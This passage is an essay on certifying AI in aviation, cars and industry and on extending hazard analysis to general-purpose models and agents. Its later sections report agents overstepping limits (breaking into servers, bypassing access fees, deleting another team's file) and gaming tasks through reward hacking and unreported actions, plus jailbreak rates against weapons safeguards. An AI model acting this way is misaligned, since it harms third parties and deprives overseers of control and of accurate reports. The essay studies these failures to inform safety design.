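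The delay also affects regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support EASA's rules. The committee's members expect regulators to accept ED-324 as a means of compliance, as they accept DO-178C for software, but no regulator can do so until it is published.

### EASA writes general rules first

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down because EASA starts with general guidance, and the American one bottom-up because the FAA starts with individual applications. The terms describe the order in which regulators write rules, not how engineers design systems. Both agencies expect an applicant to begin with the system's hazards.

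In addition to a DAL, EASA gives each application an AI level based on how much authority the system has. At Level 1, people make and carry out decisions with the system's help. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with either a person monitoring remotely or nobody involved.

The braking system's alert is a Level 1 application. If the controller could also apply the brakes, the system would move to Level 2, however severe or minor its failures might be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to this kind of change. It argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority.

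The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, sets three limits on learned components:

- with supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, they may not contain items at level A or B;
- with unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, they may contain only level D items;
- designers should not lower the assurance level of any item inside them.

EASA says that it has little operating experience with its guidance, and that there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the rule against lower assurance levels as experience grows.

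For aircraft, EASA's first limit matches the one in ED-324. Air traffic control software has its own scale, with level 1 the strictest. EASA's paper excludes levels 1 and 2 on that scale, while the 2025 draft of ED-324 excludes only level 1. A supplier could therefore follow the draft and still fall outside what EASA said it would initially accept.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposed regulations cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and does not allow learning during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce it through a controlled change.

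The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from stated rules and facts) and Level 3 systems. EASA is therefore exploring guidance for systems well beyond the scope of its proposed regulations. Applicants can use the paper to see what EASA may expect, but it is not a regulation.

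EASA has also approached some projects individually. In 2022, it issued *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition, which is a set of extra requirements for a feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA's approach differs from the FAA's in emphasis.

### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The FAA asks applicants to use existing safety processes where these are adequate. Where they are not, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method for that case and record it in an issue paper. The roadmap recommends starting with low-criticality functions and with models that no longer learn.

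Collins Aerospace took this route with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot decides what to do. Collins gave the FAA a paper describing:

- the network's design, purpose and operational design domain;
- the training data and how Collins had collected and prepared them;
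- the training procedure and tools;
- test results showing that the model met its requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see the project as proof that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm if applicants supply good data and analysis.

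That conclusion is fair for this function but doesn't carry over easily to a sign detector. The cruise-level network replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably run the old algorithm on any input to find the right answer, generate as many test cases as they wanted, and look for the largest errors. No such algorithm exists for recognising a No Entry sign, even though the braking system has the same DAL.

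| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Main route | General guidance followed by regulations | Agreements on individual applications |
| Highest level at first | C with labelled data, D with unlabelled data | No fixed ceiling, but a preference for low levels |
| Learning in service | Not allowed | Not in the first approvals |
| Main benefit for applicants | They can read most expectations in advance | They can start before the general rules exist |
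| Main drawback for applicants | The rules may arrive late or fit a project badly | They can't be sure what the FAA will accept |

A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare its evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the two authorities' existing agreement to recognise each other's findings.

### Three standards for cars

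Car makers divide safety work by the cause of the hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction because a part breaks or someone made a mistake in development. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the system has no fault but its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. Engineers call protection against these hazards safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards with guidance for AI.

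The table applies this division to a car that brakes for pedestrians.

| Problem | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A broken connection cuts off the camera | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error makes the controller ignore a valid detection | ISO 26262 |
| The network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at night | ISO 21448 |
| The designers did not plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk | ISO 21448 |
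| The training data contain too few pedestrians at night | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Developers retrain the network without checking for new errors | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Under ISO 26262, engineers develop hardware and software with methods suited to the hazard's integrity level. These methods work well for faults such as a broken connection, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when it runs exactly as its developers built it.

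ISO 21448 deals with this by classifying scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe by changing the design or limiting its use. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The pedestrian in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers had left this situation out, but it is common, so such a search could well have found it.

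Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive requirements for the AI system and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements. They also prepare an argument that the AI system is safe enough and plan how to monitor it in service. ED-324 follows a similar order, but the car standards set no general upper limit on the integrity level of a learned component.

The boundaries between the standards are not always clear. Suppose a faulty labelling tool shifts every pedestrian label in the training images slightly to the left, so the network learns to report pedestrians in the wrong place. The cause is a development mistake, which ISO 26262 covers, but the result looks like the poor performance that ISO 21448 covers. Engineers need one hazard analysis for all three standards, or each team may assume another is handling the problem.

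The standards are still changing. ISO has been preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. In 2025, it published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must eventually convert into another type or withdraw.

### Industrial systems

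For industrial machinery, TR 5469 describes the uses of AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a follow-up series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469.

The series has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC closed the vote and comment period on the committee draft of part three, the examples, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version, and national bodies can still ask for substantial changes. A factory designer can use it to prepare, but should not tell a customer that a machine complies with it.

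### Should learned components have a criticality ceiling?

The clearest argument for a ceiling is the amount of testing that each level would need. Testers need about 3/p failure-free hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure condition occurs less often than p per hour. The table assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| DAL | Acceptable probability per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
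|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Direct testing becomes impractical between levels C and B. EASA and ED-324 set their limit for supervised learning at the same point, though neither cites this calculation as the reason. Direct testing at the stricter levels is impractical for ordinary software too, but its developers can rely on requirements, traceable code and decades of experience.

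*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reaches a similar view from the research literature. Researchers have shown that conventional assurance can work up to level C for selected applications, including classifying runway signs. The paper concludes that standard verification and validation are not enough above that level.

The main argument against a ceiling is that a component's errors may do little harm in a well-designed system. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's view that the architecture should compensate for a component that engineers can assure only weakly, for example with a strongly assured runtime monitor.

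Aviation standards let designers assign a lower level to some items when independent items protect the same function. EASA's third limit removes this option for items inside a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret it to mean that an applicant can't assume a lower criticality for the learned part on the grounds that it belongs to a larger system. On that reading, even a good monitor would not lower the level of a learned part that started at A or B.

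A ceiling based on severity can also be the same for networks with very different safety evidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues formally verified safety properties of a small network for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to the same paper, exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. A small network with proved properties therefore has evidence that a large image network lacks.

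If level B rules out the learned component and level C allows it, the company has a strong incentive to argue in its hazard analysis that pilots would notice a failure in time. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Reviewers should be particularly sceptical when the assumption of an alert pilot brings a system just within the limit for learned components.

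A temporary ceiling seems justified where an aircraft would depend on the learned output, as it would in Paul and colleagues' runway system without an independent check. It is harder to justify where a verified monitor and fallback can keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does. If EASA relaxes its limits, the rule against lowering assurance levels would be a good one to relax first. The FAA has already sponsored research beyond the ceiling, in Paul and colleagues' work on how to assure a level A system.

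### Process or measured performance?

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model behaves. The FAA has described six characteristics on which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. For the sign detector, they might lead to these questions:

| Characteristic | Question for the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its answers match the labels in the data? |
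| Behaviour | What does it do inside and outside its operational design domain? |
| Expected error | How often will it be wrong on new images? |
| Level of confidence | How good is the statistical evidence for its answers? |
| Sensitivity | Does a slight change to an image change the answer? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid kind of input? |

"Precision" here means agreement with the data, not the share of reported signs that are real.

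In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford of Collins Aerospace defends the company's practice of verifying each feature by what it does and how it affects the system's safety, regardless of how engineers implemented it. On this view, pilots don't care whether a function uses a neural network as long as it works and they get an alert if it fails.

This argument is especially strong for learned components, because two teams can follow the same process with equal care and produce networks of very different quality. A team can find out whether a network recognises signs in low sun by testing it in those conditions, but not from even a complete record of its training data.

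However, the value of a performance measurement depends on how the test was done. Suppose that two suppliers each offer a detector that missed no signs in 15,000 encounters. One supplier kept its test airports out of the training data, and the other trained on images from its test airports. Only the first supplier's result is good evidence of how a detector will perform at new airports. A reviewer can discover this difference only by examining how the suppliers collected and divided their data.

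Process evidence also helps investigators after a failure. If a detector misses a portable sign, they can use the records to find out whether the training data contained any portable signs and which other versions of the network share the problem.

The two sides are closer than the FAA's objection suggests. SAE and EUROCAE describe ED-324 as performance-based and want system requirements to set how well the model must perform. EASA asks for test results on independent data and measurable limits on generalisation error. The FAA accepted a description of the training data and procedure as part of Collins's evidence.

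Paul and colleagues use a third approach, called Overarching Properties, in which developers must argue convincingly that the finished product has three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the users need. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Developers can choose their own process and evidence. Innocuity is probably the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything extra that the network has learned.

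The right balance between performance and process evidence depends on how rare failures must be. At level D, testers can measure the failure rate directly, so the safety argument can rely mostly on performance, provided that process records show the test was fair. At levels A and B, no practical test can confirm the required rate, and a careful training process doesn't establish it either. Developers who want to use learned components at those levels will need to rely more on the system's architecture for safety.

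## Applying the method to general-purpose AI models and agents

The sign detector does one job on one kind of aircraft, so its designers can work out what happens if the crew gets no warning. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, cannot start this way, because customers build the model into products that the developer may never hear about. Many of these products are agents, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

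An FHA needs a function and its worst credible effect. A model might summarise documents for a book club or a hospital pharmacy. If it leaves out a sentence, the book club loses little, but a patient might get the wrong dose. The developer can't assign a single severity to this omission, so they have no safety objective from which to derive an error rate.

Because many systems use the same model, a weakness in it can affect thousands of products at once. A company that uses the same model to do a task and to check the result has this problem on a smaller scale, since both steps are likely to have the same weaknesses.

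Agents are harder still to analyse because they choose their own intermediate actions. The designers of the braking system can list every command that the controller gives. An agent told to free up disk space might compress, move or delete files, even if the person who gave the instruction chose none of these actions. Analysts can still list the agent's tools and permissions, because every action has to go through one of them. They can also identify unsafe control actions, such as "the agent deletes a file that another team is using", even if nobody can predict when they will happen. The list of tools and permissions is much less useful if the agent can run any command on a computer connected to the internet.

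### A separate risk assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes assessing each use of a model separately. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for the security company Trail of Bits in 2023, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2026. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf argues that it would be just as unproductive to start by evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and recommends that assessors instead define an operational design domain (ODD) for the intended use and look for hazards within it.

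An ODD for a car lists things like road types and weather, which mean little for a chatbot. Khlaaf replaces them with five categories. The last column of the table gives the entries for one of Khlaaf's examples, a model that classifies skin cancers.

| Category | What it covers | Skin cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who label data or whose data trained the model | End user |
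| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises, such as the data, the model or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or race | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power | Data |

Analysts go through the categories and ask what hazards could arise from each combination, much as they would use guide words in a HAZOP. In the skin cancer example, the hazard is a dataset that represents some groups poorly. The trigger is using the model on a patient who isn't white, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, which means "critical" on a four-step severity scale and "probable" on a five-step frequency scale. The analysts then add safeguards, recalculate the rating, and repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

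Khlaaf also gives the example of workers who suffer mental distress from labeling hateful material to train a model. An analysis of only the finished product would miss this harm, because the workers may never use the product.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match human values. Alignment is a requirement for what the system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does it. For example, an automated car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement might cause a crash while changing lanes.

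The proposal gives deployers, the companies that put a model to use, a practical way to begin. However, the risk rating depends on a frequency, and Khlaaf does not cover how to estimate it. The "probable" in the skin cancer example is therefore a judgement, like the scores in an FMEA.

An ODD is also useful only if something keeps the system inside it. People will ask a recipe chatbot about medicines, and the software that recognises such questions may itself rely on a learned model. That model can misclassify a question, just as a domain detector can mistake haze for an overcast day.

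### The argument that only systems can be safe

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues go further than Khlaaf by applying the same reasoning to the whole field of AI safety. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a classifier's performance. The title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers and roads while ignoring the design of its cars.

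Kroll and colleagues argue that scores for alignment, bias and robustness cannot establish a system's safety because they describe only the model. They say this also holds for a large model that performs many functions by itself, because treating it as one component hides the many parts, inputs and human choices that went into it.

They also argue that better performance can increase harm. A more accurate face recognition model also makes surveillance more effective, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on who uses it and for what.

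Their example from aviation shows the danger of transferring evidence from one system to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A company that relies on a model's benchmark scores to justify a new product makes a similar argument, often with less evidence than Boeing had.

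Kroll and colleagues particularly criticize designs that leave the remaining risk to users. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that a patient should not take, and a nurse misses the mistake. The hospital may blame the nurse, even if the chatbot gave no information that would have helped the nurse spot it. The operator in Tempe was in a similar position, but had also broken the rules.

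This is a convincing argument that model scores are not enough. Kroll and colleagues favour using STAMP instead, the theory of accidents behind STPA, but leave open whether it suits systems that developers specify through examples. They also warn that people may mistake a completed STAMP analysis for proof of safety, the same mistake they criticise in the use of benchmarks.

### The argument for limits on the model

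A deployer's hazard analysis works only if the deployer wants to prevent the harm. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon will not do the analysis, or will not act to reduce the hazards it identifies. If a model can provide that help, so can every product that uses it, unless the product blocks the request. If a thousand products use the same model and 999 of them block dangerous requests, an attacker needs to find only the remaining one. A limit on the model itself, such as training it to refuse or leaving dangerous material out of its training data, applies to all thousand.

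Such limits are even more important when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Only the safeguards added during training remain, and a skilled user may be able to undo some of those too.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes tests of these limits. Testers use "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A success means the safeguards failed, but the answer would not necessarily enable anyone to make a weapon.

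These rates look low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵⁰ ≈ 95 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon

Closing an account after five attempts would reduce the first figure to about 7 per cent, at least until the attacker opened another. The limit on the model therefore works much better with a control in the system around it. Users who run published weights on their own computers face no such control.

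A model's habits may also carry over from one system to another. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes this argument in its headline, which predicts larger problems where the stakes are higher. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes supporting research by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, wants buyers to know that "there is reasonable alignment in there by default".

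Much of this dispute depends on where analysts draw the system's boundary. If the system is one company's product, the model is a component and its scores can't show that the product is safe. But analysts could also define the system as the model and everyone who can obtain it. "A person who intends mass murder gets expert help" is then a hazard of that system, and a limit on the model is a component requirement derived from that hazard.

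Function-first design can therefore justify limits on the model. But staying within those limits isn't enough to call a model "safe," because a model that refuses every request about weapons could still delete a hospital's records. Kroll and colleagues are right about the word "safe," but some requirements do have to apply to the model in every system that uses it, as their opponents argue.

### From a cheating rate to a decision

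The same tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The agent might tamper with the program that scores its work or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

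Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The averages ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 10,000 runs a day, these rates would produce 80 and 6,280 cheating runs respectively.

The rate alone doesn't tell a deployer whether 80 is tolerable. The table shows some hypothetical uses of the same model.

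| What the agent may do | What happens next | Likely result of 80 cheating runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes to a program | A person reviews each change and runs tests that the agent can't see | Reviewers reject most of the bad changes, at some cost in time |
| Delete files from shared storage | The storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days | Other teams lose time restoring files |
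| Delete files from shared storage | Nothing | Other teams permanently lose work |
| Submit forms to outside organisations | Nothing | False information reaches people who never agreed to deal with the agent |

If reviewers caught 95 per cent of the bad changes in the first row, four a day would still get into the program. A deployer might accept this for a photo-sharing app but not for a braking controller.

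Good checks can, in principle, matter more than a good model. At 10,000 runs a day, the model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs would get eight cheating runs past a check that catches 90 per cent of them. The model that cheats in 62.8 per cent would get about six past a check that catches 99.9 per cent. But few checks are that good against an agent looking for ways round them, and a company that had to discard more than 6,000 runs a day would probably choose another model.

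The average can also mislead a deployer whose tasks differ from the tests. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 per cent. If that scenario was clearing shared storage, and the deployer used the agent only for that, we would expect it to cheat in 2,000 runs a day instead of 80. Deployers therefore need results for each scenario, just as the designers of the sign detector need a separate miss rate for low sun.

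The results are also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. At 10,000 runs a day, that is 120 to 780 cheating runs, and a careful deployer would plan for 780.

Incidents also vary greatly in severity, so counting them is a poor substitute for grading them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved, mostly in ways other than cheating. An automatic classifier rated about 41 per cent of the incidents as harmless and 3.4 per cent as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people choose which incidents to post, so a deployer can't use these percentages to predict the effects of its own 80 runs.

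### Cheating rates depend on the surroundings

A deployer can change how often a model cheats by changing only its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often when given an instruction against it. Deployers should therefore test their instructions on the model they intend to use.

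Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had access to a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent of teammates cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

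This undermines the calculation of 80 cheating runs a day, which assumes that one run doesn't affect another. If each of the 80 cheats were visible to five other agents, and 44 per cent of those agents cheated as a result, there would be 176 more cheating runs, before any further spread. The error resembles Pai's assumption about the twelve images, because in both cases an average rate doesn't show that failures occur together.

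Most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even when a label marked it as rejected, so rejecting bad work would not be enough to stop cheats from spreading. A deployer who lets agents share their work should therefore remove cheats from the shared record, and should test the agents as a group before relying on a score from agents that worked alone.

### Tests that reached real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers:

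- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have;
- getting round a token or a fee that restricted access to data;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

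That response changed the system rather than the model. In STPA's terms, Anthropic removed a control action from the test environment instead of trying to make the model use it correctly. This works immediately, even if nobody understands why the model misbehaved. However, it doesn't protect a customer who gives Claude access to the web. Evaluations without a live connection may also reveal less about how the model behaves on the web. Anthropic could use simulated websites instead, but it would have to show that they are realistic enough, as the braking system's testers would for simulated glare.

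The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar change and no longer gives models internet access as standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access for that test, as was standard at the time.

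Four earlier incidents partly support both sides of the dispute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same commands would have done no harm in a simulation. As in the Moscow landing, the controller's process model did not match reality, and testing Claude more thoroughly inside a correctly isolated simulation would not have revealed the faulty connection.

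But the incidents also show why the model's own behaviour matters. In its first account, Anthropic said that the models were running without the filters and monitoring used in a public release, but still had their safety training. Once the barrier between the test and the internet had failed, that training was the main remaining protection, and it did not prevent the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both operational security and the models. It says the models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

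### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The car industry's practice of documenting a supplier's assumptions about a part offers a starting point for dividing the analysis between the model developer and the deployer. Neither can do all of it alone, because the developer knows how it trained the model and can test it before anyone else, while the deployer knows what the agent may do and who could get hurt.

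The developer should show:

- how much the model could help someone who wants to cause mass harm, and how well its safeguards withstand repeated attempts;
- how often it cheats or exceeds its instructions in each kind of task, with confidence intervals;
- the conditions behind those figures, including the instructions, the tools and whether the agent worked alone;
- which safeguards are part of the model's training and which the developer adds when it runs the model.

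A deployer who runs the model on its own computers may lose the added filters and monitoring without realising that the published test results depended on them.

The deployer should analyse:

- the losses and hazards of its particular use, within a stated operating domain;
- each of the agent's tools and permissions, and the contexts in which using them would be unsafe;
- whether its checks can catch the model's typical errors, or share the same weaknesses;
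- whether the people who supervise the agent have enough time and information to intervene.

STPA suits much of this work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to frontier AI, the most advanced models, and argues that the resulting loss scenarios could inform risk assessments better than unstructured hazard analysis could.

Some information has to pass between the two throughout the life of the product:

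| Information | Who provides it | Why the other party needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses and untested uses | Developer | The deployer can add checks or avoid those uses |
| Notice of a new model version, with results on the same tests | Developer | The deployer's earlier measurements may no longer apply |
| Warnings about failures at other customers | Developer | The same weakness may affect every system that uses the model |
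| The intended use, tools and number of runs | Deployer | The developer can test the model in realistic conditions |
| Incidents and near misses, with records of what the agent did | Deployer | The developer can look for the cause and warn others |

Kroll and colleagues stress that documents do little by themselves. They want organisations to be able to trace a system's behaviour back to particular requirements and decisions, especially where one group hands work to another. Before the agent that clears shared storage is launched, someone at the deploying company should have to read the developer's results and decide whether the agent may delete files. If the results show that it cheats in 20 per cent of such tasks, the company could let it propose deletions and have ordinary software block the deletion of any file used in the past month.

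Outside tests like Gray Swan's are a useful check on the developer's figures. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Deployers should still run their own tests on the tasks they care about.

This division of duties works badly when the developer publishes the weights, because it may not know who the deployers are and can't withdraw the model if it discovers a dangerous weakness. Such a developer should finish its misuse tests before release, and those tests should assume that some users will remove the safeguards. A deployer that can't get the figures it needs should measure them itself. If it can't, it should design the system as though the agent will eventually do the most harmful thing its permissions allow.
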